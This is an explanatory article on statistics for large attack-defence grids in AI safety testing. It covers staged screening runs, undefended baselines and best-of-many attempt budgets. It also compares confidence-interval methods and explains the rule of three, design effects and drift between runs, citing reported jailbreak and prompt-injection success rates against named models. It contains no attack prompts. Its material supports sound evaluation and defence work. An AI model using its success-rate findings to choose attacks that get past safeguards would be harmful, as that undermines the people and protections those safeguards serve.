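# Testing large grids of AI attacks and defences in stages: small screening samples, confirmatory runs and inconclusive results

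## What an attack-defence grid measures and why it outgrows small hardware

An attack-defence grid is every combination of the AI models, attacks and defences that a research team tests. The models are mostly large language models, programs that respond to a written prompt with text or, when they work as agents, with actions such as sending an email. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and an attack is any method of getting unwanted behaviour despite this training. A jailbreak works through the user's own prompt, while a prompt injection works through instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. A defence is anything added to stop attacks, such as a filter that screens the prompt or a second model that checks the answer before the user sees it.

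Researchers build grids because results for one combination are a poor guide to results for another. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 jailbreaks and 15 defences and found no defence that was best in every case. The success of attacks also varied between models. With no added defence, FlipAttack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and on none against Claude Sonnet 4.

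### Cells, trials and baselines

A cell is one combination of a model, an attack and a defence (or no defence). A trial is one run in a cell, which a judge scores as an attack success or failure. A cell's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of its trials that succeed, so 7 successes in 20 trials give an ASR of 35%. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model. Judges make mistakes, and they make them more often on some models' answers than on others.

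Every pairing of a model with an attack also needs a cell without any defence, the undefended baseline. An ASR of 0% behind a filter is no evidence that the filter works if the attack also scored 0% without it. Luo and Han measure a defence by the fraction of the baseline rate that it removes, (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before, which is undefined when the baseline is zero. They ran their main defence tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, both old models, because attacks still succeed often enough there for a defence to show an effect, and because the runs were cheaper. A defence may look good only on weak models, so they also tested their three recommended combinations of defences on two newer small models, where the combinations removed between 85% and 100% of the baseline rate.

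The literature also uses "baseline" to mean the harmful request sent with no attack applied. That condition belongs in a grid too, and the easiest way to include it is to count the plain request as one of the attacks.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and any set of test prompts is a sample of those a team could have used. Rerunning the same cell with fresh prompts will therefore give a somewhat different ASR. The observed rate is an estimate of an unknown true rate, the share of trials that would succeed in an endless run. A confidence interval expresses how far the rate observed in a given number of trials may be from the true rate.

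Two rates should be compared only if they estimate comparable things, and running more trials does not help establish that. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the study and serve as evidence that the new treatment is better for a wider population. If the researchers had instead followed the new group for two years and the standard group for three, the comparison would be invalid, however large the sample and however statistically certain the difference.

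Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies regularly make comparisons that no competent medical study would make. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying true rates are worth comparing. To check this, a team has to write down what counts as success, which population of harmful requests it has in mind, and what the attacker may do and spend. The second, measurement validity, is that the prompts and judge the team actually uses capture what it wrote down.

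Prompts fail this test more often than one might expect. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's usage policy. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that plainly broke no rule. A model does nothing wrong by answering those two, but its answers still raise the ASR.

Attacks and defences are easier to compare fairly within a single grid than across papers, because one team can use the same prompts, judge and attacker's budget in every cell. The team must still choose to do this, and the budget is what teams most often fail to keep constant.

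### One attempt or the best of many

Some studies give an attack one attempt at each harmful request and count the successes. Others allow many attempts and count the request as broken if any of them works. Both call the result an attack success rate. For a request on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

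Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has a success probability $p$ of 1%, 90 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%. The increase comes entirely from the extra attempts, not from any improvement in the attack.

One published comparison scored a single response per request for one attack and 392 for another, and reported attack success rates of 31% and 89%. Its conclusion was that the second attack was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, so the two figures are no more directly comparable than a two-year and a three-year survival rate.

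Luo and Han's results for plain requests show that the number of attempts affects the success rate even without an attack. They sent the same 100 harmful requests, unaltered, under four different attempt budgets. On Vicuna, the share of requests with at least one success rose from 58% with 5 attempts to 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. On Llama 2, another open model from 2023, it rose from 4% to 9% over the same range. Because the budget can affect one model much more than another, a ranking of models or attacks can depend on which budget the team chose.

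Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they allowed each attack at most five responses per request. On Vicuna, with 50 requests, the attack labelled Rewriting first scored 64% and the one labelled DeepInception 32%. Under the limit, Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also left Rewriting with fewer starting points for its search, so the reversal cannot be attributed entirely to the number of responses.

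The same problem arises with current models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces benchmark figures in which attackers with 15 prompt injection attempts succeed 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.9% of the time against Anthropic's Sonnet 5. A single attempt against Sol succeeds 3.1% of the time, so comparing that figure with Sonnet 5's 15-attempt rate would wrongly make Sol look safer.

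The formula cannot be used to calculate a benchmark's success rate over many attempts from its single-attempt rate, because it describes one request with one fixed $p$, and a benchmark mixes requests of very different difficulty. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Putting 4.7% into the formula yields 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the reported rate, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. This is probably because some targets fail quickly and others almost never do, so most of the later attempts are made against targets that are hard to break. To measure the risk from an attacker with a hundred attempts, a team therefore has to run close to a hundred attempts.

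Even a matched budget does not make rates from different studies comparable. Three of them sent plain harmful requests repeatedly to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2:

| Study | Requests | Responses per request | Sampling temperature | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | 160 | 50 | 2.0 | 83% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | 100 | 0.8 | 50% |
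| Luo and Han | 100 | 80 | 1.0 | 9% |

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words. The request sets differ too, and the second and third studies used different judges. The table doesn't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap between 9% and 83%. The strongest jailbreak in the study from which Chouldechova and colleagues took their requests had scored 88% on this model, under a judge not identical to theirs. The first row shows that merely repeating a request up to 50 times came close to that. They recommend that any attack scored by its best of many attempts should have to beat plain repetition under the same budget.

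Either way of counting is legitimate if it is used across the whole grid, but the choice matters for a team with little hardware because it affects how many model runs each trial needs. A trial takes one run if it is a single attempt but may take ten if it is the best of ten attempts, and either way it produces a single success or failure.

### 288 cells on one graphics card

A team with one graphics card might test six models against eight attacks under six defence conditions (no defence and five defences). That makes 6 × 8 × 6 = 288 cells, of which 48 are undefended baselines. In this example, a trial is one attempt with one verdict and takes 10 seconds, including the defence and the judge.

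At 200 trials per cell, the grid needs 57,600 trials, which take 160 hours, or nearly a week of uninterrupted computing. Because the number of cells is the product of the numbers of attacks, defences and models, a ninth attack adds 36 cells and 20 hours, and a seventh model adds 48 cells and almost 27 hours. If the team discovers on day six that a bug in the judge has changed which answers the attacks receive, it has to start the whole run again. If it counts the best of ten attempts as one trial and always uses all ten, the run takes 1,600 hours.

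Ten seconds per trial is also optimistic. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports computing times on a single Nvidia L40S, a data-centre card with 48 GB of memory. The faster attacks took between half an hour and an hour to run through 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. An attack that computes gradients through the model took 3 to 10 hours, or roughly one to three minutes per request. If two of the eight attacks in the example needed three minutes per trial, the full grid would take 840 hours, or five weeks. Defences can also add time. In *MetaPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents, a full round of defence tests took about a day per benchmark, and most of that time went to defences that run the agent again or consult a guard model at every step.

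Few academic teams can solve this by adding hardware. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) ran its attack and defence experiments on two RTX 4090s, consumer cards with 24 GB of memory each, and describes this setup as what most current researchers and developers have available. Luo and Han used about 2,200 GPU-hours on much larger data-centre cards, which would take about three months on a single card.

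Those 2,200 hours did not cover a full grid. Nineteen attacks, 15 defences and the study's nine models would make 2,565 defended cells, not counting combinations of defences, and Luo and Han call testing every attack against every defence prohibitively expensive. They first ran all 19 attacks on six undefended models and kept five. With budgets of 5 to 80 attempts per request, that step alone allowed for about 340,000 attempts. They then dropped the defences that did most harm to ordinary answers, and tested the remaining attacks against the remaining defences. They concede that this order can miss an attack that does poorly against undefended models but would defeat one particular defence, because the attack is dropped before it is tested against that defence.

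Large grids are still hard to repeat when the models are rented through a provider's interface. *MetaPI* ran on one workstation, with hosted models for nearly everything, and testing all its defences on three benchmarks cost about 87 dollars. But its figures come from single runs. Repeating the whole set ten times would cost around 870 dollars and take about ten days per benchmark if the rounds ran one after another.

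### Two stages

The alternative is to run few trials on most cells and many on a few. In the example, 20 trials in each of the 288 cells take 16 hours, and retesting 40 cells with 200 new trials each takes a little over 22 hours more. The total is 13,760 trials in about 38 hours, a bit less than a quarter of the time the full grid would take.

1. List every cell, undefended baselines included, and fix what a trial is: the prompts, the number of attempts, the model settings and the judge.
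2. Run the screening pass, with 20 trials in every cell.
3. Apply a promotion rule, written before the screening pass began, to choose the cells that go on. Each defended cell takes its undefended baseline along with it.
4. Write down the claims to be tested, for instance that defence 3 lowers the success rate of attack 5 on model 2.
5. Do the confirmatory run, with 200 new trials in each of the 40 promoted cells, and leave the screening trials out of the count.
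6. Report each rate with its 95% confidence interval, and for each claim state whether the data support it, contradict it or leave it inconclusive.

Baselines take up some of the 40 places, which leaves fewer for defended cells. If every promoted cell comes from a different pairing of model and attack, the list holds 20 defended cells and 20 baselines. If the promoted cells cluster in a few pairings, up to 33 defended cells can share seven baselines.

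Leong (2026) used the same pattern with smaller samples in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*. Leong screened 18 open models with ten runs each, then tested nine of them with 40 runs per cell, 5,040 runs in all.

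## The confidence interval of a single cell

Leong's screen gave each model ten runs. Suppose an attack fails in all ten runs of one cell and succeeds in three of ten in another. The observed rates are 0% and 30%, but many true rates could produce either result. A cell's confidence interval can be calculated in several ways. The best-known formula performs worst with small samples and with rates near zero, and both are common in a grid of working defences.

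### The binomial model and 95% coverage

The standard intervals for a success rate assume the binomial model. It applies when the team fixes the number of trials $n$ in advance, every trial ends in success or failure, every trial has the same probability of success $\theta$, and no trial's outcome affects another's. Here $\theta$ is the cell's true ASR. The probability of exactly $k$ successes is then

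$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\,\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

Trials that share a prompt or a template often break the independence assumption, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

Ten trials can give a badly wrong estimate even when the model holds. If an attack's true success rate is 20%, the chance that all ten trials fail is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A grid with nine such cells will contain, on average, about one in which the attack appears not to work at all.

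A method of calculating intervals has 95% coverage if, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true rate. In a grid of 288 cells, about 14 intervals would miss the true rate, and the data would not show which ones. The 95% describes the method, but people often misread it as the probability that a particular interval contains the true rate, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. A Bayesian interval does have that meaning, but it requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

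With $n$ trials there are only $n+1$ possible results, so the coverage of any of these methods jumps up and down as the true rate changes. A method with nominal 95% coverage may actually cover 99% at one true rate and 90% at another. The size and direction of these departures from 95% are what matter when judging a method.

### Four ways to calculate the interval

Write $\hat p = k/n$ for the observed rate and $z = 1.96$, the value that cuts off the outer 5% of a normal distribution. The textbook formula, known as the Wald or normal-approximation interval, is

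$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), by which the average of many independent trials roughly follows a normal distribution. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The formula estimates it from the observed rate, which makes the interval unreliable when that rate is near 0% or 100%. With 0 successes in 10 trials, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although ten failures don't prove that the attack never works. With a few successes, the lower limit can be negative, as it is for one, two or three successes in a 20-trial cell.

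The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses the same normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed one. It contains every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $\theta$, whose two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

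The interval's midpoint is the success rate the cell would have had with about 1.9 more successes and 1.9 more failures. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the observed rate is 30%, the midpoint is 36%, and the interval runs from 11% to 60%. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which for ten trials is 3.84/13.84, or 28%. The limits always stay between 0% and 100%, and the width is never zero.

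The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the true rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. If $B(q;a,b)$ is the point below which a share $q$ of a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ lies, the limits are

$$B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1)\quad\text{and}\quad B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k).$$

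The lower limit is 0 when there are no successes, and the upper limit is 1 when there are no failures. This construction guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, as long as the binomial model holds. The guarantee makes the interval wider, and coverage is often well above 95%.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, then after $k$ successes in $n$ trials the updated belief, or posterior, is

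$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k),$$

and the middle 95% of this distribution is the interval. A common variant, the Jeffreys interval, adds one half to each count instead of one.

The table applies all four methods to the two cells. The last column gives each method's exact coverage for ten trials and a true rate of 10%, which is typical of a screen.

| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Coverage at a true rate of 10%, ten trials |
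|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 65% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 93% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% | 99% |
| Beta posterior | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% | 93% |

The Wald interval performs so badly because, at a true rate of 10%, about 35% of ten-trial samples contain no successes. For those samples the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

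The Wald interval also does not improve steadily as trials accumulate. At a true rate of 50%, its coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials and 90.4% with 18. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, describe its coverage as chaotic and find that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe to use are unreliable. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. Goldstein-Greenwood (2025), in *Poor performance of Wald CIs for proportions*, quotes a 2023 article in which Andersson calls for removing the Wald interval from statistics courses and complains that quite a few textbooks still include it.

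The Wilson interval has a weakness too, at true rates just above zero. With ten trials and a true rate of 1.7%, its coverage is only 84%. Most samples at that rate have no successes, and the interval then contains the true rate. But a single success raises the lower limit to 1.8%, just above the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit for 1 success in 10 is 0.3%. Wilson is a good default for a whole grid, and Clopper-Pearson is safer for the few cells where a team wants to make a firm claim about a very low rate. SciPy, a standard Python library, calculates both.

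### Interval width by number of trials

The next table gives Wilson intervals for three observed rates, with the width in percentage points in brackets.

| Trials | Observed 0% | Observed 10% | Observed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 27.8% (27.8) | 1.8 to 40.4% (38.6) | 23.7 to 76.3% (52.7) |
| 20 | 0 to 16.1% (16.1) | 2.8 to 30.1% (27.3) | 29.9 to 70.1% (40.1) |
| 50 | 0 to 7.1% (7.1) | 4.3 to 21.4% (17.0) | 36.6 to 63.4% (26.7) |
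| 100 | 0 to 3.7% (3.7) | 5.5 to 17.4% (11.9) | 40.4 to 59.6% (19.2) |
| 200 | 0 to 1.9% (1.9) | 6.6 to 14.9% (8.4) | 43.1 to 56.9% (13.7) |
| 500 | 0 to 0.8% (0.8) | 7.7 to 12.9% (5.3) | 45.6 to 54.4% (8.7) |

For rates in the middle of the range, halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many trials. In the example, the interval around 50% is 40 points wide with the screening pass's 20 trials and 14 points wide with the confirmatory run's 200. Estimating such a rate to within 5 points either way takes about 380 trials, which is over an hour of computing per cell at ten seconds a trial. Leong's second stage, with 40 runs per cell, gives an interval about 30 points wide at an observed rate of 50%. That is narrow enough to tell a mostly successful attack from a mostly unsuccessful one, but too wide to rank attacks of similar strength.

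In cells without successes, by contrast, the upper limit is almost inversely proportional to the number of trials, so ten times as many trials cut it from 16.1% to 1.9%.

### How the methods performed in simulations

The true rate of a real cell is unknown, so coverage has to be checked on simulated data. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 evaluations in total. They calculated intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Five repetitions with different random seeds changed the coverage figures by about a tenth of a percentage point.

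The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage even at the small sizes. The Wald interval fell short at every size, and at 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Clopper-Pearson had the opposite problem, and its intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Their title warns against the Wald interval below "a few hundred datapoints", but they deliberately give no exact threshold because the size at which it becomes reliable depends on the case.

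They also found the Wald interval's two obvious failures in real results. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, some models' intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

An average over all true rates from 0% to 100% is kind to the Wald interval, because only a fifth of those rates lie within 10 points of either end. Defended cells tend to gather near zero. A second set of simulations comes closer to that situation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data, and tests the candidate methods first. For success-or-failure data Arawjo used twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them at or below 10% or at or above 90%, with 2,000 simulated samples in each setting. The nominal coverage was 95%:

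| Method | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |

An interval's coverage can be much lower in some settings than its average suggests. In its worst setting, the Wald interval contained the true rate only 17% of the time, compared with 91% for Wilson and 95% for Clopper-Pearson. Overall, Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true rate 97.6% of the time and were about a tenth wider than Wilson's.

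Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the score on the full set as the true value. Wilson intervals contained that value 95.8% of the time and Wald intervals 90.6%. Wilson's coverage was also higher in the artificial data, by a wider margin.

The bootstrap, which many researchers use when they distrust a formula, is also unreliable for small samples. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed trials, with replacement, and takes the interval from the spread of their averages. If all ten trials failed, every resample consists of ten failures, so the interval again has zero width, however many resamples are drawn. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples and still found coverage well below the nominal level, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100.

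### Minimum sample sizes and screens of ten trials

The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Taken at face value, this minimum would rule out a screen with ten trials per cell, such as Leong's.

Arawjo wanted a floor below which the package makes no guarantees, and describes the choice of 15 as only loosely based on the simulations. At about that sample size, the simulated tests had the most difficulty keeping false positives rare while still detecting real differences. The floor also draws on earlier evidence that a method for correcting AI judges' errors works poorly with very few human labels. These reasons have little to do with the interval of a single success rate, for which the same work recommends the Wilson interval from 10 items upwards.

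A ten-trial interval is therefore usable, but it supports only coarse conclusions. If all ten trials succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%, and if none do, from 0% to 28%. Ten trials can separate attacks that nearly always work from attacks that rarely do. They can't show whether a defence has brought an attack down to 5% or only to 20%, and a team should not publish a ten-trial rate as an estimate of the cell's true rate. Deciding where to spend the next 200 trials is a less demanding use, because a wrong choice may waste computing time or miss a finding but does not by itself publish a false number. The example's 20 trials meet the minimum in any case, provided they use 20 different prompts, since the package counts items and not repeated runs.

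### What zero successes show

Many defended cells will finish with no successes. If the true rate is $\theta$, the chance of this in $n$ trials is $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $\theta$ gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$\theta_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this "rule of three" in 1983. The true rate could be as high as about 15% after 0 successes in 20 attempts, and about 1.5% after 0 in 200. The rule gives a one-sided bound, with the full 5% allowance for error on the upper side. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on that side, so its upper limit is nearer 3.7/n. Both are legitimate, but a report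 has to state which one it uses.

An upper bound is available after any clean result, however small the sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far such a result should change anyone's mind. (Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it.) Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model's rate of harmful answers is at an unacceptable level $p$, or it is at an acceptable level $rp$, with $r$ usually set to one half. A clean result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate against the acceptable one by

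$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

A value near 1 means that the result has hardly changed the odds. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, the value is 0.77 when the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result of a test can shift the odds, given the testing budget.

When the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a team needs 138 clean trials to halve the odds that a model has the unacceptable rate, 458 to cut them to a tenth and 915 to cut them to a hundredth. A different standard requires that a model with a true rate of 1% have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. That takes 299 trials, roughly what the rule of three gives when solved for the number of trials. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough for all of these except the 915-trial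 case, and a clean result on it puts a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate.

The required numbers of trials are inversely proportional to the rate, so at 0.1% each is about ten times larger, and a tenfold shift takes 4,602 trials. With a ceiling of 100,000 trials, even a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Running 100,000 trials for one cell would take more than eleven days on the example's graphics card. Kaur argues that for failures that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

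The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. Kaur derives the threshold from the odds before the test and from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If it is a hundred times worse and the odds start out even, the clean result has to cut the odds to a hundredth, which takes 915 trials at a 1% rate.

The sample sizes also depend on the acceptable rate. Telling 1% from 0.5% is hard because the two are close. If the acceptable rate were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, a tenfold shift would take 255 clean trials instead of 458. A team using this calculation should therefore choose both rates before it sees the data.

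Kaur found that at a 1% rate and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both are evidence that the rate is below 1%, so this doesn't show that clean benchmarks outweigh observed failures. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520, and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so even one harmful answer favours the lower rate. At low enough rates, a single harmful answer does count against the model, and below about 0.13% it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

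In the 288-cell example, 20 clean trials in the screening pass barely distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, since they multiply the odds of 1% against 0.5% by 0.90. They distinguish larger rates much better, cutting the odds of 30% against 15% by a factor of almost 50. The screening pass can therefore show that a defence has stopped an attack from working often. A confirmatory cell with 0 successes in 200 trials multiplies the odds of 1% against 0.5% by 0.37. This meets the weakest of Kaur's standards but not the 5% standard, which would require 99 more clean trials.

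All this assumes that the test could have exposed a problem. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chances that a testing procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. If these chances are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to cut the odds as much. If the chances are 90% and 85%, one unsuccessful attempt cuts the odds by only a third, even though the procedure works just as often on unsafe models. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a model known to have the harmful capability, on which the team measures how often its procedure works. In a test of whether a defence stops an attack, the undefended baseline serves a similar purpose.

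The number of trials must also match the procedure. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial, and a second trial means starting over with a different operator or random seed.

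## What a binomial interval leaves out

A binomial interval covers only the chance error that comes from running a limited number of independent trials. Real test runs contain other errors, some of which do not shrink with more trials. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured prompt injections against agents that hold a secret. They list attack wording, differences between runs, and the sampling of trials as sources of variation in their success rates, but their Wilson intervals cover only the sampling. Incorrect verdicts from judges add further error.

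### Repeats at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model always chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score. Many teams use this setting to make their results reproducible. If it worked perfectly, ten runs of one prompt would all produce the same answer, and ten verdicts would provide no more information than one.

The copies are not always identical. Computers round their results, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In fast inference software, that order depends on the batch, the group of requests that the graphics card processes together (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In a demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B answered one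 prompt alone and in four different batches. Three of the batched answers matched the one it gave alone, and the fourth diverged at the 58th token.

When a model is run again on the same prompt, the verdict on its response changes much less often than the text. In repeat runs at temperature zero in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical byte for byte, but 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused changed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found a similar range when four models answered the same 6,596 school mathematics questions twice, with 1.2% to 2.3% of the outcomes changing. Agents may be less stable. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), only 100 of 180 pairs of repeated agent runs had identical output, although different output need not mean a different outcome.

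A team that runs 20 prompts ten times each at temperature zero therefore has little more information than 20 trials would give. If it enters 200 trials in the Wilson formula, the interval will be far too narrow. Two hundred different prompts run once each at temperature zero would still count as 200 trials, because the randomness comes from which prompts are drawn.

### Repeats of one prompt and the design effect

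At higher temperatures the answers vary more, but repeats of one prompt still tend to have the same outcome, because some prompts nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. The intraclass correlation $r$ measures this clustering. It is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of success, and 1 if all repeats of a prompt always agree. With $m$ repeats of every prompt, the variance of the cell's ASR exceeds the binomial variance by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

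$$1+(m-1)r.$$

Each trial shares its prompt with $m-1$ others, and each of those adds $r$ to the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. For 20 prompts with 10 repeats each and $r=0.5$, the design effect is $1+9\times0.5=5.5$, so the 200 trials give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The table shows other ways of dividing 200 trials between prompts and repeats at the same $r$.

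| Prompts | Repeats of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Wilson interval at an observed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 36 | 35% to 65% |
| 40 | 5 | 3.0 | 67 | 38% to 62% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.5 | 133 | 42% to 58% |
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 43% to 57% |

Adding repeats of the same prompts soon stops helping. At $r=0.5$, 20 prompts give no more information than 20/0.5 = 40 independent trials, however many times each is repeated.

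Published results suggest that 0.5 is a realistic value of $r$. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to describe how the chance of success varies between harmful requests. Under that model, $r=1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. They find that common jailbreaks often have $\alpha$ below 1 and $\beta$ below 2, which puts $r$ above 0.25.

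Clustering can be much stronger. Rahman and Kim tried five wordings of one attack on GPT-4o, ten times each. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 points. That implies an $r$ of about 0.8, so the 50 trials give only about as much information as six independent ones. At temperature zero, $r$ comes close to 1. In a cell with an ASR near 50%, the verdict changes in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* would correspond to an $r$ between 0.91 and 0.98.

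The design effect matters for claims about prompts in general. If a claim concerns only the 20 prompts tested, the differences between them are not a source of error, and repeats at a normal temperature do make the estimate more precise, but few readers are interested in only those 20 prompts.

To allow for clustering without estimating $r$, a team can average the repeats of each prompt and treat the averages as its data. The standard error of the cell's ASR is then the standard deviation of these averages divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

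### Drift between runs

The true rate of a cell may also change from one run to the next. Rahman and Kim ran the same configuration of GPT-4o twice, with eight attack wordings and 20 trials of each. One run had 51 successes in 160 trials and the other had 64, or 32% and 40%. (They call this a 13-point swing, but 13 is the difference in successes. The rates differ by 8 percentage points.)

If all 160 trials in each run were independent, a gap of this size would be 1.5 standard errors, which is not unusual. But both runs used the same wordings, and most of those succeeded either almost always or almost never, so chance should cause little variation between runs. With the wordings held fixed, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 200 times. Something other than sampling probably changed, though the data do not show what. GPT-4o runs on its provider's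 servers, where users cannot control the model's software.

Rahman and Kim decline to rank conditions whose rates differ by less than this swing. To test whether the agent's confidentiality policy made a difference, they compared the rates with and without it within a single run. The rates were 32% and 38%, with overlapping intervals, and they concluded that the policy contributed little.

More trials in the same run do not reduce drift. The two runs suggest a standard deviation between runs of roughly 5 points, though two runs give only a crude estimate. With 200 trials and a 50% rate, drift of that size would widen the interval from about ±7 points to about ±12. With 2,000 trials in the same run, the interval would still be about ±10 points.

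A local model avoids silent updates by a provider, but its results depend on settings that teams often leave unreported. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable set-ups, varying the template that formats the conversation, the filter on the attack's tokens and the numerical precision of the model. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, a common way to fit a model on a graphics card with little memory, lowered it from 77% to 71%. Leaving out the system message, which gives the model standing instructions at the start of a conversation, lowered it to 47%. A team that changes any of these settings halfway through a grid can mistake the change for the effect of a defence. For this reason, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* excludes from its repeat runs one model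 whose original answers came from a different version of the inference software.

### Errors by the judge

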